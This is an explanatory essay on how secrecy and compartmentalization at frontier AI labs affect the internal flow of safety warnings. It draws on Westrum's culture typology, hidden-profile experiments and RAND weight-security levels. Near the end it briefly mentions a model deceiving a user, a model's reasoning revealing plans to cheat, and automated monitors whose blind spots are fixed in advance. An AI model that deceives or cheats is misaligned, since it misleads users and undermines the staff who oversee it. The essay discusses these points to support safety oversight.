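# Secrecy and compartmentalization at AI labs and the free flow of safety information inside them

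## What generative information flow requires, and what AI labs keep secret

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. They keep much of what they know secret from outsiders, as most technology companies do. They also keep some of it from most of their own staff, because a rival or a foreign intelligence service can recruit an employee or break into an employee's account. But they rely on their staff to notice when a model behaves strangely or a safeguard fails, and to tell someone who can act on it, who often works in another department.

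People who study accidents have long worried that news of this kind doesn't reach those who need it. The sociologist Ron Westrum gives a military example in *Getting information flow* (2016). In 1992, American helicopters and fighter jets had a near miss over Iraq. Army and Air Force personnel talked about it one night in a bar they shared, but nobody called to report it. Two years later, fighters shot down two Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people.

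The people in the bar had a warning, which here means a staff member's observation that something may be unsafe or wrong, whether or not it proves correct. An AI company needs to share its warnings without revealing its secrets, but sometimes the same sentence contains both.

### Three cultures

In *A typology of organisational cultures*, Westrum (2004) sorts organizations by how they handle information, especially signs of trouble. The paper appeared in a medical journal, but the scheme dates from 1988 and had already proved useful in aviation and nuclear power.

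The argument starts with leaders, who show what matters to them by what they reward, punish and fund. Their staff come to share these preoccupations, which then determine what staff do with the information that reaches them.

In a pathological culture, leaders care most about their own power and glory, and people treat information as a personal resource to withhold, dole out or use against colleagues. Leaders in a bureaucratic culture care about rules, positions and departmental turf. Information there goes through the standard channels, which often fail in a crisis. On September 11, 2001, the New York police knew that the north tower of the World Trade Center was about to collapse but did not tell the firefighters inside, many of whom died.

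In a generative culture, leaders care about the mission, and people ask who needs the information now. They will cross departmental lines or use a back channel to get it to them. Westrum's examples of such cultures include China Lake, a US Navy weapons laboratory. Information flows well only when it answers the receiver's need, arrives in time and comes in a form the receiver can use, so volume alone is not enough.

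The difference is easy to see in how organizations treat people who bring bad news. *Generative organizational culture*, a guide from DORA, a Google research program on software teams, reproduces the typology as a table. Pathological organizations punish messengers, bureaucratic ones neglect them, and generative ones train them. After a failure, a pathological organization looks for a scapegoat and a bureaucratic one for justice, while a generative one tries to find out what went wrong. *Information Flow Cultures* (Westrum, 2021) illustrates the generative response with a prototype Redstone rocket that veered off course and crashed. Analysis found no cause, and Wernher von Braun's team faced redesigning the missile from scratch. Then an engineer admitted touching a circuit with a screwdriver and drawing a spark, which turned out to be the cause. Von Braun sent the engineer a bottle of champagne.

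### Alignment, awareness and empowerment

A climate of good information flow shapes three conditions in the workforce, according to Westrum.

Alignment means that people identify with the mission of the whole organization. In a bureaucratic culture, they identify with their own department and fight for it regardless of the effect on the rest of the organization. In a pathological culture, they are loyal to a person or a clique.

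Awareness means that people know how their work fits into the wider situation. The technicians who improvised a change to a measuring rod for the Hubble Space Telescope did not know what depended on it and did not clear the change with the engineers. The telescope went into orbit unable to produce a sharp image. Westrum puts the cost of the repair at about $3 billion.

Empowerment means that people can act on what they notice, or at least speak up and expect something to happen. It affects whether they think about a problem at all. Managers of the space shuttle Columbia believed they could do nothing to save the craft if it were damaged. They made little effort to get photographs of it in flight, and even obstructed colleagues who were trying to.

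Years later, the head of a nuclear power plant asked Westrum how to be sure of hearing "faint signals", meaning early, ambiguous signs of trouble. Westrum's eventual answer was close to the original list, with one change. Staff must feel aligned with management and empowered to speak, and must also feel that they have, or can get, the expert knowledge to tell whether something is wrong. That last requirement is the hardest to meet in a company that compartmentalizes its secrets, because a person may see something odd and have no way to look up whether it matters.

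### Six responses to an anomaly

Westrum also classifies how organizations respond to signs of trouble. The table explains the six responses using one invented case, in which an engineer at an AI company finds that the software for catching dangerous behavior by AI agents ignores any session longer than an hour.

| Response | Meaning | Illustration (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Silence or punish the person who raised it | A manager threatens the engineer with a poor review for mentioning the gap again. |
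| Encapsulation | Seal the news off so that it goes no further | The team files the finding where only the team can read it. |
| Public relations | Present the matter so that it seems harmless | An all-staff message says the software covers "nearly all" sessions. |
| Local fix | Repair the one case | The team patches its own copy and tells nobody else who runs the software. |
| Global fix | Repair the fault wherever it occurs | The company patches every copy. |
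| Inquiry | Find out why the fault arose and what else shares the cause | The company asks why its tests missed the gap, and what else those tests would miss. |

Suppression marks a pathological culture, while global fixes and inquiry go with a generative one. Bureaucracies prefer the three in between.

Those middle responses can kill people even when no one intends harm. Westrum's example of encapsulation is an airliner crash in Italy. Heavy pressure from the French aviation industry led to an accident report that avoided assigning blame, and no one issued a worldwide alert that one wing could suddenly drop under certain conditions. The failure to warn may have contributed to the crash of a related aircraft, an ATR-72, at Roselawn, Indiana, in October 1994.

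A hospital in Attleboro, Massachusetts, provides an example of inquiry. In 1999 a urologist there noticed two patients with prostate cancer whose biopsies had come back negative. The hospital audited 279 biopsies and found 20 wrong. It then announced that consultants would check about 6,000 more, reported itself to the state authorities, kept its staff informed and wrote 88,000 letters to patients. Its managers later said they could find no measurable harm to workload or finances.

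### How strong the evidence is

Westrum acknowledges that the relationship between culture and performance is statistical, so an organization can do well without being generative if, for example, it has a brilliant algorithm or a charismatic leader. He also acknowledges that there are many case studies but few systematic tests.

The best evidence for Westrum's typology available in 2004 was organizational researcher Amy Edmondson's comparison of nursing supervision in eight hospital departments. Nurses reported far more errors where supervisors encouraged openness, with a tenfold gap between the best and worst departments. But Edmondson had not designed the study to test the typology, and nurses in departments with few reports may have been fixing mistakes without writing them up. Westrum calls the numbers "suggestive, not definitive".

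Evidence on outcomes is weaker. A 1986 study linked cooperation in intensive care units to lower mortality, but a follow-up did not confirm the link. Westrum himself commented, "If culture makes a difference, it should not be so hard to detect."

Later support comes mostly from software. DORA measures culture by averaging how strongly staff agree with six statements, including that people are not punished for delivering bad news. High scores predict better software delivery and organizational performance, but neither outcome measures how many accidents were prevented.

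Another problem with applying the scheme to AI is that good information flow helps an organization reach its goals, whatever they are, and safety may not come first among them. A lab whose real mission was to ship before its rivals could use excellent information flow to ship faster. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, nonetheless uses the typology. It describes a scale of safety cultures from pathological to generative and recommends that auditors check whether a company looks for hidden faults before they cause incidents. On the present evidence, auditors would learn a good deal from such a check about whether warnings are likely to surface, but less about whether the company's models are safe.

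### What a lab protects, and from whom

A frontier lab has at least four kinds of secrets to protect, which differ in how they can leak and whom a leak would harm.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, stored as a file. Anyone who copies the file can run the model at once, without doing any research of their own. The file is large and stored in known places, so a company can keep it on guarded servers.

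Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make AI training or use cheaper or better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, includes among them new model designs, ways of cleaning training data, techniques for improving a model after its main training, and tricks for running it faster. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief still needs chips, data and capable engineers to exploit a stolen method, but can then use it in one model after another. People can carry methods out in their memory, and some of the most valuable are short enough to be revealed in an overheard phone call. The 20 experts consulted for the report worried most about leaks through people, including recruited or planted employees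 and staff who say too much at a conference or a party.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort the attackers who might want a lab's weights or methods into five levels. The lowest is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. The highest is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with about 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion. Insiders are at the third level, with criminal syndicates and industrial spies. A disgruntled senior researcher has far less money than a syndicate but already has access to the secrets, so a lab has to protect them from its own staff as well as from outsiders.

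Hazardous knowledge is anything that would help someone do serious harm, such as a reliable way to get a model to assist with a biological weapon. The risk of harm from spreading true information is called an information hazard. Labs have to keep hazardous knowledge from the general public as well as from rivals and spies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some techniques for getting more out of a model are cheap enough for a small group or even one person to apply to a publicly available model. Publishing such knowledge can therefore be worse than having a single competitor steal it, and the victims would be members of the public.

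Commercial plans, such as release dates, prices, unannounced products and deals under negotiation, are the most ordinary of the four. Companies keep them from competitors, journalists and investors. A leak loses the company money or the element of surprise, and most of these plans stop being secret on the day they are announced.

### Three ways of keeping information back

Outward secrecy means keeping information from people outside the organization while letting staff share it with each other. A company can practice it strictly and still let any engineer ask any other engineer anything.

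Compartmentalization goes further by dividing the organization's secrets so that each member of staff sees only some of them. An attacker who takes over one account or recruits one employee then gets only the secrets in that person's compartment. Under the usual rule, need-to-know, a person receives a secret only if someone with authority, rather than whoever holds the information, has judged that the person's job requires it.

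Brass-Gershovich and colleagues show the difference with a hypothetical researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data. Another team has a secret recipe for training models cheaply, and Chen needs to know how its efficiency depends on the data. With no compartments, she asks a colleague, who pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. Under informal need-to-know, Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the other team, who sends a summary of what Chen needs without the recipe itself. Under formal compartments, each team's secrets have a codeword and a separate confidentiality agreement. Someone cleared for the recipe writes the summary and sends it through a logged channel, and the first transfer between the two compartments sets off an alert. At the strictest level, staff on the most sensitive work have access to only one compartment.

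Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard compartmentalization as the central principle for protecting algorithmic secrets, because these secrets, unlike model weights, cannot be kept on one server. They leave each company to decide which methods warrant compartmentalization. They expect the stricter levels to slow research and hamper collaboration, and the experts they consulted disagreed about whether the protection justifies these effects.

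Hiding bad news to protect someone's position is neither of these things, though it can be mistaken for them. In 2003 the chief actuary of Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people, produced budget estimates that disturbed the administration. His superior, Tom Scully, threatened to fire him if he spoke about them. The estimates were awkward for people in charge but would not have helped an attacker. Westrum uses the episode to illustrate pathological handling of information.

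At an AI lab, a manager doing the same thing would have a better excuse, because so much there really is confidential. A manager who wants to keep a failed safety test from spreading can call the details sensitive, and may even be right about some of them. One way to tell whether secrecy is the real reason is to leave out the secret and see whether the manager still objects. The head of the recipe team could give Dr. Chen a summary because only the recipe needed guarding. Someone protecting a reputation will object to the summary too. The test doesn't work when the warning is useless without the secret, as can happen with hazardous knowledge. In that case, the person who is refused may be unable to tell an honest refusal from a self-serving one.

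## The argument that compartments and generative flow cannot coexist

Secrecy could make an AI company miss warnings even if every manager is honest about it and never uses it to hide bad news. People who each know part of a problem may never learn that the parts are connected.

At a hypothetical lab, one team prepares training data by secret methods. A member notices that a new batch includes a long list of dangerous requests, each labeled as dangerous, and logs it as clutter. Another team runs a secret test of how well the company's model recognizes dangerous requests. When the score jumps, the team reports it as good news. Anyone who knew both facts would suspect that the model had memorized the test and the score meant nothing, but neither team has any reason to ask the other.

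Cases like this suggest an argument that a company must choose between compartments and a generative culture:

1. Many serious problems show only when someone combines facts from different places.
2. Compartments keep those facts apart.
3. Under need-to-know, someone must judge that a person needs a fact before that person receives it, and nobody can judge this before knowing that the facts matter together.
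4. So a compartmentalized company loses warnings that a generative one would catch.

The reasoning is sound if the premises are true, but each of them is true only in part.

### Problems that need two facts

Some of Westrum's cases fit the first premise. Only someone who knew both what the technicians had changed and what depended on it could have seen the danger to the Hubble telescope. In other cases, compartments weren't the obstacle. The engineer who caused a spark in von Braun's rocket knew everything that mattered, and so did the crews who discussed their near miss in a bar. Whether the news got out depended on whether people expected to be heard, punished or ignored.

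Case studies do not show what share of warnings depend on combining two facts, and a company can hardly count the problems it never noticed. The share is probably high at AI labs, because a model's behavior depends on its data, its training method and the software around it, which different teams usually handle. Even so, the argument covers only those warnings, and a lab that abolished its compartments but kept punishing people who report problems would still lose the others.

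### Who judges need, and when

Teams can often share a warning across compartments without revealing the secrets those compartments protect. The data team could tell the testers that its latest batch includes labeled dangerous requests without saying how it collects or cleans data. Dr. Chen's summary of the secret recipe worked the same way.

A generative culture also doesn't require that everyone see everything. A company that sends every document to every employee may well fail Westrum's test of good information flow, because employees can easily miss the line that matters among thousands of irrelevant ones.

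Need-to-know systems and generative cultures both distribute information according to need, but they differ in who judges the need and when. Under need-to-know, a person with authority judges it, usually in advance, and denies access until someone makes a case for it. In a generative culture, whoever holds the information considers who could use it when it starts to look important, and sends it to them unless there is a reason not to.

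The third premise is the strongest, because no official can foresee everything that each compartment will need to know from the others. Ten compartments form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, and nobody can think through what might go wrong in each. People who lack a fact can't help the official, because they don't know it exists. At the wartime uranium plants in Oak Ridge, for example, the physicist Richard Feynman found people storing material without knowing that too much of it together could start a chain reaction.

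Still, a company can often predict which kinds of facts matter together before it knows of any particular problem. Engineers know that training data can contaminate a test, so a standing rule could require the data team to tell the testers about any batch that looks like test material. If the testers had found the jump in the score suspicious, they could also have asked the whole company whether anyone could explain it, and someone on the data team might have made the connection.

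These remedies fail when nobody has predicted the connection and nobody is puzzled. In the invented case, the score was good news, which people seldom investigate. The remedies also fail when the answer comes too late. A question that has to pass through two managers and a summary-writer may take a week to answer, and the company may release the model before then.

### The damage to awareness

Compartments harm awareness of how one's work fits into the wider situation more directly than they harm Westrum's other two conditions. A tester who has no idea how the data team works cannot guess which of its routine events would matter to a test. The company can repair some of this harm with little effort by telling all staff which teams exist, what each is responsible for and what sort of news each would want to hear, while still keeping the methods secret.

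Compartmentalization is less of a threat to alignment with the organization's mission. Staff can share a mission without knowing each other's secrets, and one of Westrum's examples of a generative culture is a weapons laboratory. But people who work for years inside a compartment may become loyal to it instead of to the mission.

Compartments weaken empowerment indirectly. An employee may have permission to raise concerns but not know whom to tell, or how much they can safely say. Someone who has often heard "you aren't cleared for that" may stop asking questions, much as the Columbia managers made little effort to look for damage they thought nobody could repair.

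### When people are free to talk

The argument also assumes that a company without compartments would put the facts together. Experiments on small groups give reason to doubt this.

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Each student read descriptions of the candidates, handed them back and then met three others to reach a joint decision. Each candidate's full profile held 16 facts. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad and four neutral, while B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral.

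In some groups every member read the full profiles. In the others, Stasser and Titus divided the facts so that each member got a misleading picture. In one version, a member saw only two of A's good points but all four of the bad ones, and all four of B's good points but only one bad one. The four members together held every fact, so they could have rebuilt the full profiles by talking. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, meaning that the best option is visible only when the members pool what they know.

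Of the 18 groups with full information, 83% chose candidate A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with split information. The students were free to share anything and had been told in the instructions that other members might hold different facts.

Discussion tended to strengthen students' first impressions. In the version that favored B, 61% of students preferred B before they talked and 75% did afterwards, while support for A fell from 25% to 20%. After the discussion, students in the split groups remembered more of the winner's good points, which most of them had read at the start, but they did not learn the bad points that their colleagues could have told them. Only seven split groups chose A, and in each of them at least two members had preferred A before the discussion.

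Stasser and Titus explain this by two biases in what people bring up. People mention facts that support the option they already prefer, and a fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up than a fact that one person knows. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it. In a group of four, a fact known to everyone comes up 76% of the time, and a fact known to one member comes up 30% of the time. In a group of eight, the first figure rises to 94% and the second stays the same.

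In a second version of the split condition, Stasser and Titus divided the facts so that some members leaned toward B and others toward C. They expected the disagreement to draw out more evidence, but these groups chose A no more often than groups in the first version.

A later meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), which pooled the results of 65 hidden-profile studies, confirms the pattern. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a study of group decisions, reports that groups with split information in the meta-analysis were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had all the information. Tausczik and Huang, in *The Impact of Group Size on the Discovery of Hidden Profiles*, describe the meta-analysis's average effects as very large. They add that larger groups did worse and that meeting in person rather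 than talking by computer made no significant difference.

These findings only partly support the incompatibility argument. Splitting the evidence is very harmful, as the argument requires, but the harm occurred even among people who could say whatever they liked. Any company with specialists splits its facts among them, with or without secrecy rules, so a lab that abolished its compartments would recover only some of its lost warnings. To recover more, it would also have to get people to say what only they know. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on the facts they had in common, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of the decision.

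The experiments probably overstate the loss in a real company. The designers chose the facts to mislead, the students argued from memory, and nothing depended on the outcome. Engineers can go back to their documents and keep talking for weeks. They may also believe that their question has a right answer, and *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* suggests that groups overlook less when they believe this. Whether a piece of software has a bug is such a question, but whether a model is safe enough to release is more a matter of judgment, like choosing a candidate.

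In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups evidence about a crime and asked them to name the culprit. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same evidence. Groups with members who knew each other did better when each person held clues the others lacked, because they pooled their information, while strangers just added up their opinions. Compartments can therefore also do harm long before a warning arises, by keeping people in different teams from getting to know each other. A company can reduce that harm without revealing secrets, for example by moving staff between teams or seating them together at lunch.

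Another remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favored option. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but they also had more personal conflict. The benefit may shrink when the evidence is more thoroughly hidden.

Adding people doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Tausczik and Huang ran online discussions among 4 to 32 people, and gave each rare fact to a quarter of the participants so that large groups would not be at a disadvantage. Larger groups shared more facts but had more trouble clearing up misunderstandings, and people in medium-sized groups did best.

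AI agents, which now do some of the work inside labs, have similar trouble. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks in which each agent gets some common facts and a private clue. According to *Consilience* (2026), groups of language models fail in many of the same ways as groups of people. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) uses tasks that a single agent can solve when it has all the facts, so a group's failure suggests a problem with the exchange between agents rather than weak reasoning. A lab that gives each agent access to one compartment can't count on messages between agents to make up for the separation.

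### A model of secrecy against communication

Spies and terrorists face a starker version of the same trade-off, since one captured member may lead the police to the others. *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks* (Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers, 2009) works out mathematically which pattern of contacts suits such an organization best.

*Coöperatieve speltheorie en terroristische netwerken* (Hamers, Husslage and Lindelauf, 2019) describes a model that treats members of a network as points and links any two who communicate directly. The model balances two quantities. The first is information, which measures how directly messages travel. It is 1 divided by the average number of links on the shortest route between two members, taken over all pairs, so it equals 1 when everyone can talk directly to everyone else.

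The second is secrecy, the share of the network that stays hidden, on average, after the enemy detects one member. Every member is equally likely to be the one, and detection then exposes each of that member's direct contacts with probability *p*. For a network with *n* members and *m* links,

secrecy = (*n*² − *n* − 2*pm*) / *n*².

Each extra link lowers secrecy, and lowers it more when *p* is high. The best network has the highest product of information and secrecy. This rule comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining, and in effect it gives the two equal weight.

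The best network depends only on *p*. It is all-to-all when *p* is below one half and a star when *p* is above one half. In a star, one central member talks to everyone and the others talk only to the center. The table shows the results for ten members.

| Network of ten | Links | Information | Secrecy if *p* = 0.2 | Product | Secrecy if *p* = 0.8 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-all | 45 | 1.00 | 0.72 | **0.72** | 0.18 | 0.18 |
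| Star | 9 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.76 | **0.42** |

At exactly one half the two networks tie, with a product of 0.45 each.

Hamers and colleagues give Operation Susannah, an Israeli secret mission in Egypt in the early 1950s, as an example of an all-to-all network in the wrong conditions. Its members all knew one another, so once the Egyptian secret service got the names of one suspect's contacts, it was able to catch the whole group. The Israeli defense minister, Pinhas Lavon, had to resign.

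The star's weakness is that, with *p* at 0.8, capturing its center exposes seven of the nine others on average. The basic model assumes the center is no more likely than anyone else to attract attention. Lindelauf and colleagues also studied a version in which members who handle more traffic are easier to detect. In that version, the best networks are rings with extra links, or wheels, which spread the traffic among members. The working paper that preceded the article, *The Influence of Secrecy on the Communication Structure of Covert Networks* (2008), describes the solutions as "cellular-like".

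For an AI lab, *p* can stand for how much a spy who controls one employee learns about the secrets of the people that employee talks to. The lab can lower *p* without cutting any links if colleagues exchange summaries instead of pasting whole recipes into chat. Every contact is a danger when *p* is high, but when it is low, the best option in the model is to let everyone talk to everyone. On this reading, a lab can restrict what passes through a channel instead of closing it, which weakens the incompatibility argument.

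The model is a guide to thinking, not a measurement. Hamers and colleagues turned to theory partly because reliable data on covert networks hardly exist. Giving secrecy and communication equal weight is a choice, and a lab that feared a missed danger more than a stolen method would give communication more weight. More important here, the model captures how easily a message travels once someone has decided to send it, but leaves out the harder step of noticing that two facts belong together.

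### A worked example

This calculation includes that step, using invented numbers. A company has 50 staff and ten secrets, each in its own compartment. The company's model has a flaw that only someone who knows two particular secrets can spot, and each person who knows both has a 5% chance of spotting it. Each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it each year.

If the company is fully open internally, all 50 people know both facts. The chance that all of them miss the flaw is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the company catches it about 92% of the time.

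Now suppose that each person belongs to two compartments picked at random. Ten compartments form 45 pairs, so each person has a 1-in-45 chance of holding the right pair and about a 0.11% chance of both holding it and spotting the flaw. The chance that at least one of the 50 people spots the flaw is about 5%. About a third of the time, nobody in the company holds both facts.

Finally, the company adds three cross-cleared reviewers, who have access to all ten compartments. Because their job is to look for problems, each has a 20% chance of spotting the flaw. All three miss it 51% of the time (0.8³), and the company as a whole now catches it about 52% of the time.

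| Arrangement | People holding both facts, on average | Chance of catching the flaw | People holding any one secret, on average | Yearly chance that a given secret leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully open | 50 | 92% | 50 | 4.9% |
| Two compartments each | 1.1 | 5% | 10 | 1.0% |
| The same, plus three reviewers | 4.1 | 52% | 13 | 1.3% |

On these numbers, compartments without reviewers greatly reduce warnings, which is consistent with the incompatibility argument. Adding three reviewers restores about half of the lost warnings and raises the leak risk by 0.3 percentage points. But the result depends heavily on several assumptions.

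One assumption is that people spot or miss flaws independently, but colleagues with the same training tend to share blind spots. Suppose half of all flaws are ones nobody at the company could recognize, and everyone is twice as likely to spot the rest, so each person's average stays the same. The open company's chance of catching a flaw then drops from 92% to 50%, while the chance with compartments and reviewers drops only from 52% to 40%. Much of the apparent advantage of openness comes from counting 50 similar people as 50 independent chances.

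The calculation also assumes that people in an open company pay as much attention to each fact as people in a compartment do. They may pay less, because they have five times as many secrets to keep up with and may assume that someone else is checking. If each person's chance of spotting a flaw falls from 5% to 1%, the open company catches 39% of flaws, fewer than the company with compartments and reviewers. The two companies catch the same share when that chance is about 1.4%.

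The calculation also assumes that no information passes between compartments, which biases it against them more than any other assumption does. On average, about 18 of the 50 staff hold exactly one of the two facts. Suppose each of them has a 2% chance of catching the flaw by finding that fact odd, asking around and getting a usable summary of the other. The company then catches 34% of flaws without reviewers and 66% with them. The summaries do not spread the secrets themselves, so the leak risk barely changes.

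The detection rate also depends heavily on the reviewers' skill. If they are no better than ordinary staff, each with a 5% chance of spotting the problem, the rate falls from 52% to 19%. Reviewers who understand data, training and security well enough to see how they interact are rare, and a lab will also want them to build models.

The leak figures also understate the risk the reviewers pose. Each reviewer knows all ten secrets, so a single disloyal one could leak everything, and a foreign intelligence service would know whom to approach. If being targeted raised each reviewer's yearly chance of leaking from 0.1% to 1%, the risk for any one secret would rise to 3.9%, not far below the open company's, and the yearly risk of losing all ten at once would be 3%.

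Who picks the reviewers and who decides what they may see also matter. Suppose a manager persuades the company to keep them out of one of the ten compartments. That compartment figures in nine of the 45 pairs, so the overall detection rate falls from 52% to 42%. The company might accept that drop to protect an especially sensitive project. But the rate for flaws that involve the closed compartment falls back to 5%, and a manager with something to hide would choose to close the compartment where those flaws lie.

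## Guarding model weights without restricting what staff may say

The worked example treated every secret as something a person knows and could repeat. Model weights are different, because nobody can memorize hundreds of billions of numbers. A company can lock up the file and still let all its staff discuss what the model does and what might be wrong with it. This doesn't work for an unpublished training method, because a good description of the method reveals it.

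Weights may therefore be the secret that a lab can guard with the least risk of suppressing safety warnings. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, focuses on weights partly for a similar reason. A model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together, is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take out of the lab, and many people need to know it. Weights fill terabytes, and most people who use them don't need to be able to read the whole file.

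### How the protections work

A company starts by keeping only a few copies of the weights, all on guarded servers rather than laptops. Other protections depend on this. For example, a limit on outgoing data works only if it covers every connection from every place that holds the weights, as *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) notes.

Two-person authorization prevents anyone from accessing the weights alone. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's process. An employee who needs access logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason. A second person must approve the request, and the permission expires after a limited time. Someone who takes over a single employee's account is therefore less likely to reach the weights.

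A hardened interface is software that lets people use a model without letting them copy it. A tester can send the model a question and read the answer, but has no command for downloading the model's weights. With such interfaces, a company can let more people work with a model without raising the risk of theft.

Limiting how fast data can leave a data center slows the theft of model weights but barely delays written reports, because weight files are much larger. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, a thief cannot have taken more than that, whatever the method of attack. At a limit of 1 megabyte a second, a 1-terabyte weight file would take about 11.6 days to leave, which gives the company time to notice, while a 10-kilobyte incident report would take a hundredth of a second. Even if the limit were a hundred times stricter, the report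 would take only a second.

An isolated network goes further by having no connection to the internet. An attacker then has to get into the building or recruit someone who works there. Staff vetting, which includes background checks and interviews, is meant to make recruitment harder.

Most of these measures control who can access a file, so an engineer who sees the model deceive a user can still tell the whole company. The main exception is a warning about the protections themselves. For its higher security levels, RAND recommends that a company treat details of how it guards the weights as sensitive, so an engineer who finds a gap can't describe it in an all-staff channel. But the engineer can give the details to the security team and tell everyone else that there is a gap and who is fixing it.

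### Five security levels and current practice

RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts to define five security levels, one for each of five levels of attacker. Each security level includes the measures of the levels below it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later used the same five attacker levels for algorithmic secrets.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
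| SL1 | Amateurs | Give access only to relevant groups of staff, and log it |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Keep weights only on servers, and track copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Harden interfaces, require several people's approval, start an insider-threat program |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Limit outgoing data in hardware, isolate storage, test employees' integrity |
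| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolate the network completely, supervise everyone's access |

The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed more about the higher ones. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some considered cheap and very useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The most controversial measures were those likely to damage productivity, collaboration and culture. No one could reach SL5 in 2024.

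When Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, it tried one of the disputed measures, preliminary limits on outgoing data, as part of more than 100 security controls. It found that setting up the limits forced it to learn how data left its systems. Its security standard for that release did not cover "sophisticated insiders", a group that included anyone who could request access to systems that process the weights, so the company still relied heavily on those people's honesty.

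Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, updated in April 2026, recommends a security level somewhat above SL2 for models that could seriously help with biological, cyber or similar attacks. The measures added to SL2 may include insider-risk teams and background checks. The framework recommends SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI development, and SL4 for models that could do the work of any Google team improving AI. It adopts RAND's goals but not its lists of specific measures, and it often cites harm to innovation as a reason not to recommend higher levels.

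According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's current framework, released in 2026, protects model weights with encryption and approval by several people, and lets employees trigger the company's response to a safety incident by reporting it. OpenAI has since tightened isolation and monitoring, this time to contain models that are good at hacking. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* links the change to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and to tests of a model called Astra.

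*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed plan for the highest level. It is a draft by a nonprofit task force that consulted security staff from several labs. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Under the draft, a lab would develop its most sensitive models on an isolated network. The weights would stay in even more isolated "weight enclaves", where only approved code could run and hardware would cap outgoing data. Anything too big for the cap would have to travel on encrypted physical media. The task force doubts that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Much of this has yet to be built, so labs have time to find out first how it would affect internal safety warnings.

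### Research that needs the weights

People can find many of a model's faults by asking it questions, but interpretability researchers need direct access to the weights because they examine the numbers inside a model as it works to find out why it behaves as it does. Thiergart and colleagues propose that these researchers work inside the enclaves, with interactive coding banned and all code tested and cryptographically signed before it can run.

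Such a rule slows exploratory research. A researcher chasing an odd result may change a few lines of code and check the output 20 times in an afternoon. If each change took a day to approve, that afternoon's work would take four working weeks. The researcher could still report any problem to anyone, but would find fewer problems.

The outgoing limit restricts how much data staff can send elsewhere for analysis. Suppose a large model produces 2 megabytes of internal activity per token (a word or part of a word). The table uses invented sizes to compare a recording of that activity over 10,000 tokens with the incident report and the weight file.

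| Item | Size | Time to leave at 1 megabyte a second | Time to leave at 10 kilobytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | 10 kilobytes | 0.01 seconds | 1 second |
| Internal activity for 10,000 tokens | 20 gigabytes | 5.6 hours | 23 days |
| Weight file | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days | 3.2 years |

At the stricter limit, the weights are much safer, but researchers outside the enclave can hardly study the model's internals at all.

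A lab can recover some of this research. Researchers can develop their methods on less sensitive models, which the draft standard allows outside the enclaves. They can also get approval for a general tool with adjustable settings, so a new question doesn't always require new code. But faults that appear only in the strongest model will still be hard to explore.

The limit may even reduce how much of a model's output staff can read. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, but that reasoning can show safety staff that a model is planning to cheat. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* sketches a stricter arrangement, in which the most capable models only answer limited questions from a weaker model, which writes the full text. A lab could run automated monitors inside the enclave and send out only their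 alerts, but this has the same weakness as need-to-know, because someone would have to decide beforehand what the monitors should look for.

Two-person authorization can also hinder a researcher who suspects a fault, who has to give a reason for opening the weights to an approver. If the approver is responsible for the model, they may prefer not to know. A lab can choose approvers from another department and keep a record of refusals. It can also let one person shut a model down without a second approval. The US government guidance reproduced in the draft standard warns about requiring two approvals when safety requires an immediate response.

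### Watching the people near the weights

Vetting can't catch everyone, so security programs also monitor staff once they're hired. In the draft standard, this ranges from periodic criminal-record checks and account audits for ordinary staff to intensive monitoring of how the weights' custodians use sensitive systems. If someone shows signs of risk, the company can suspend their access.

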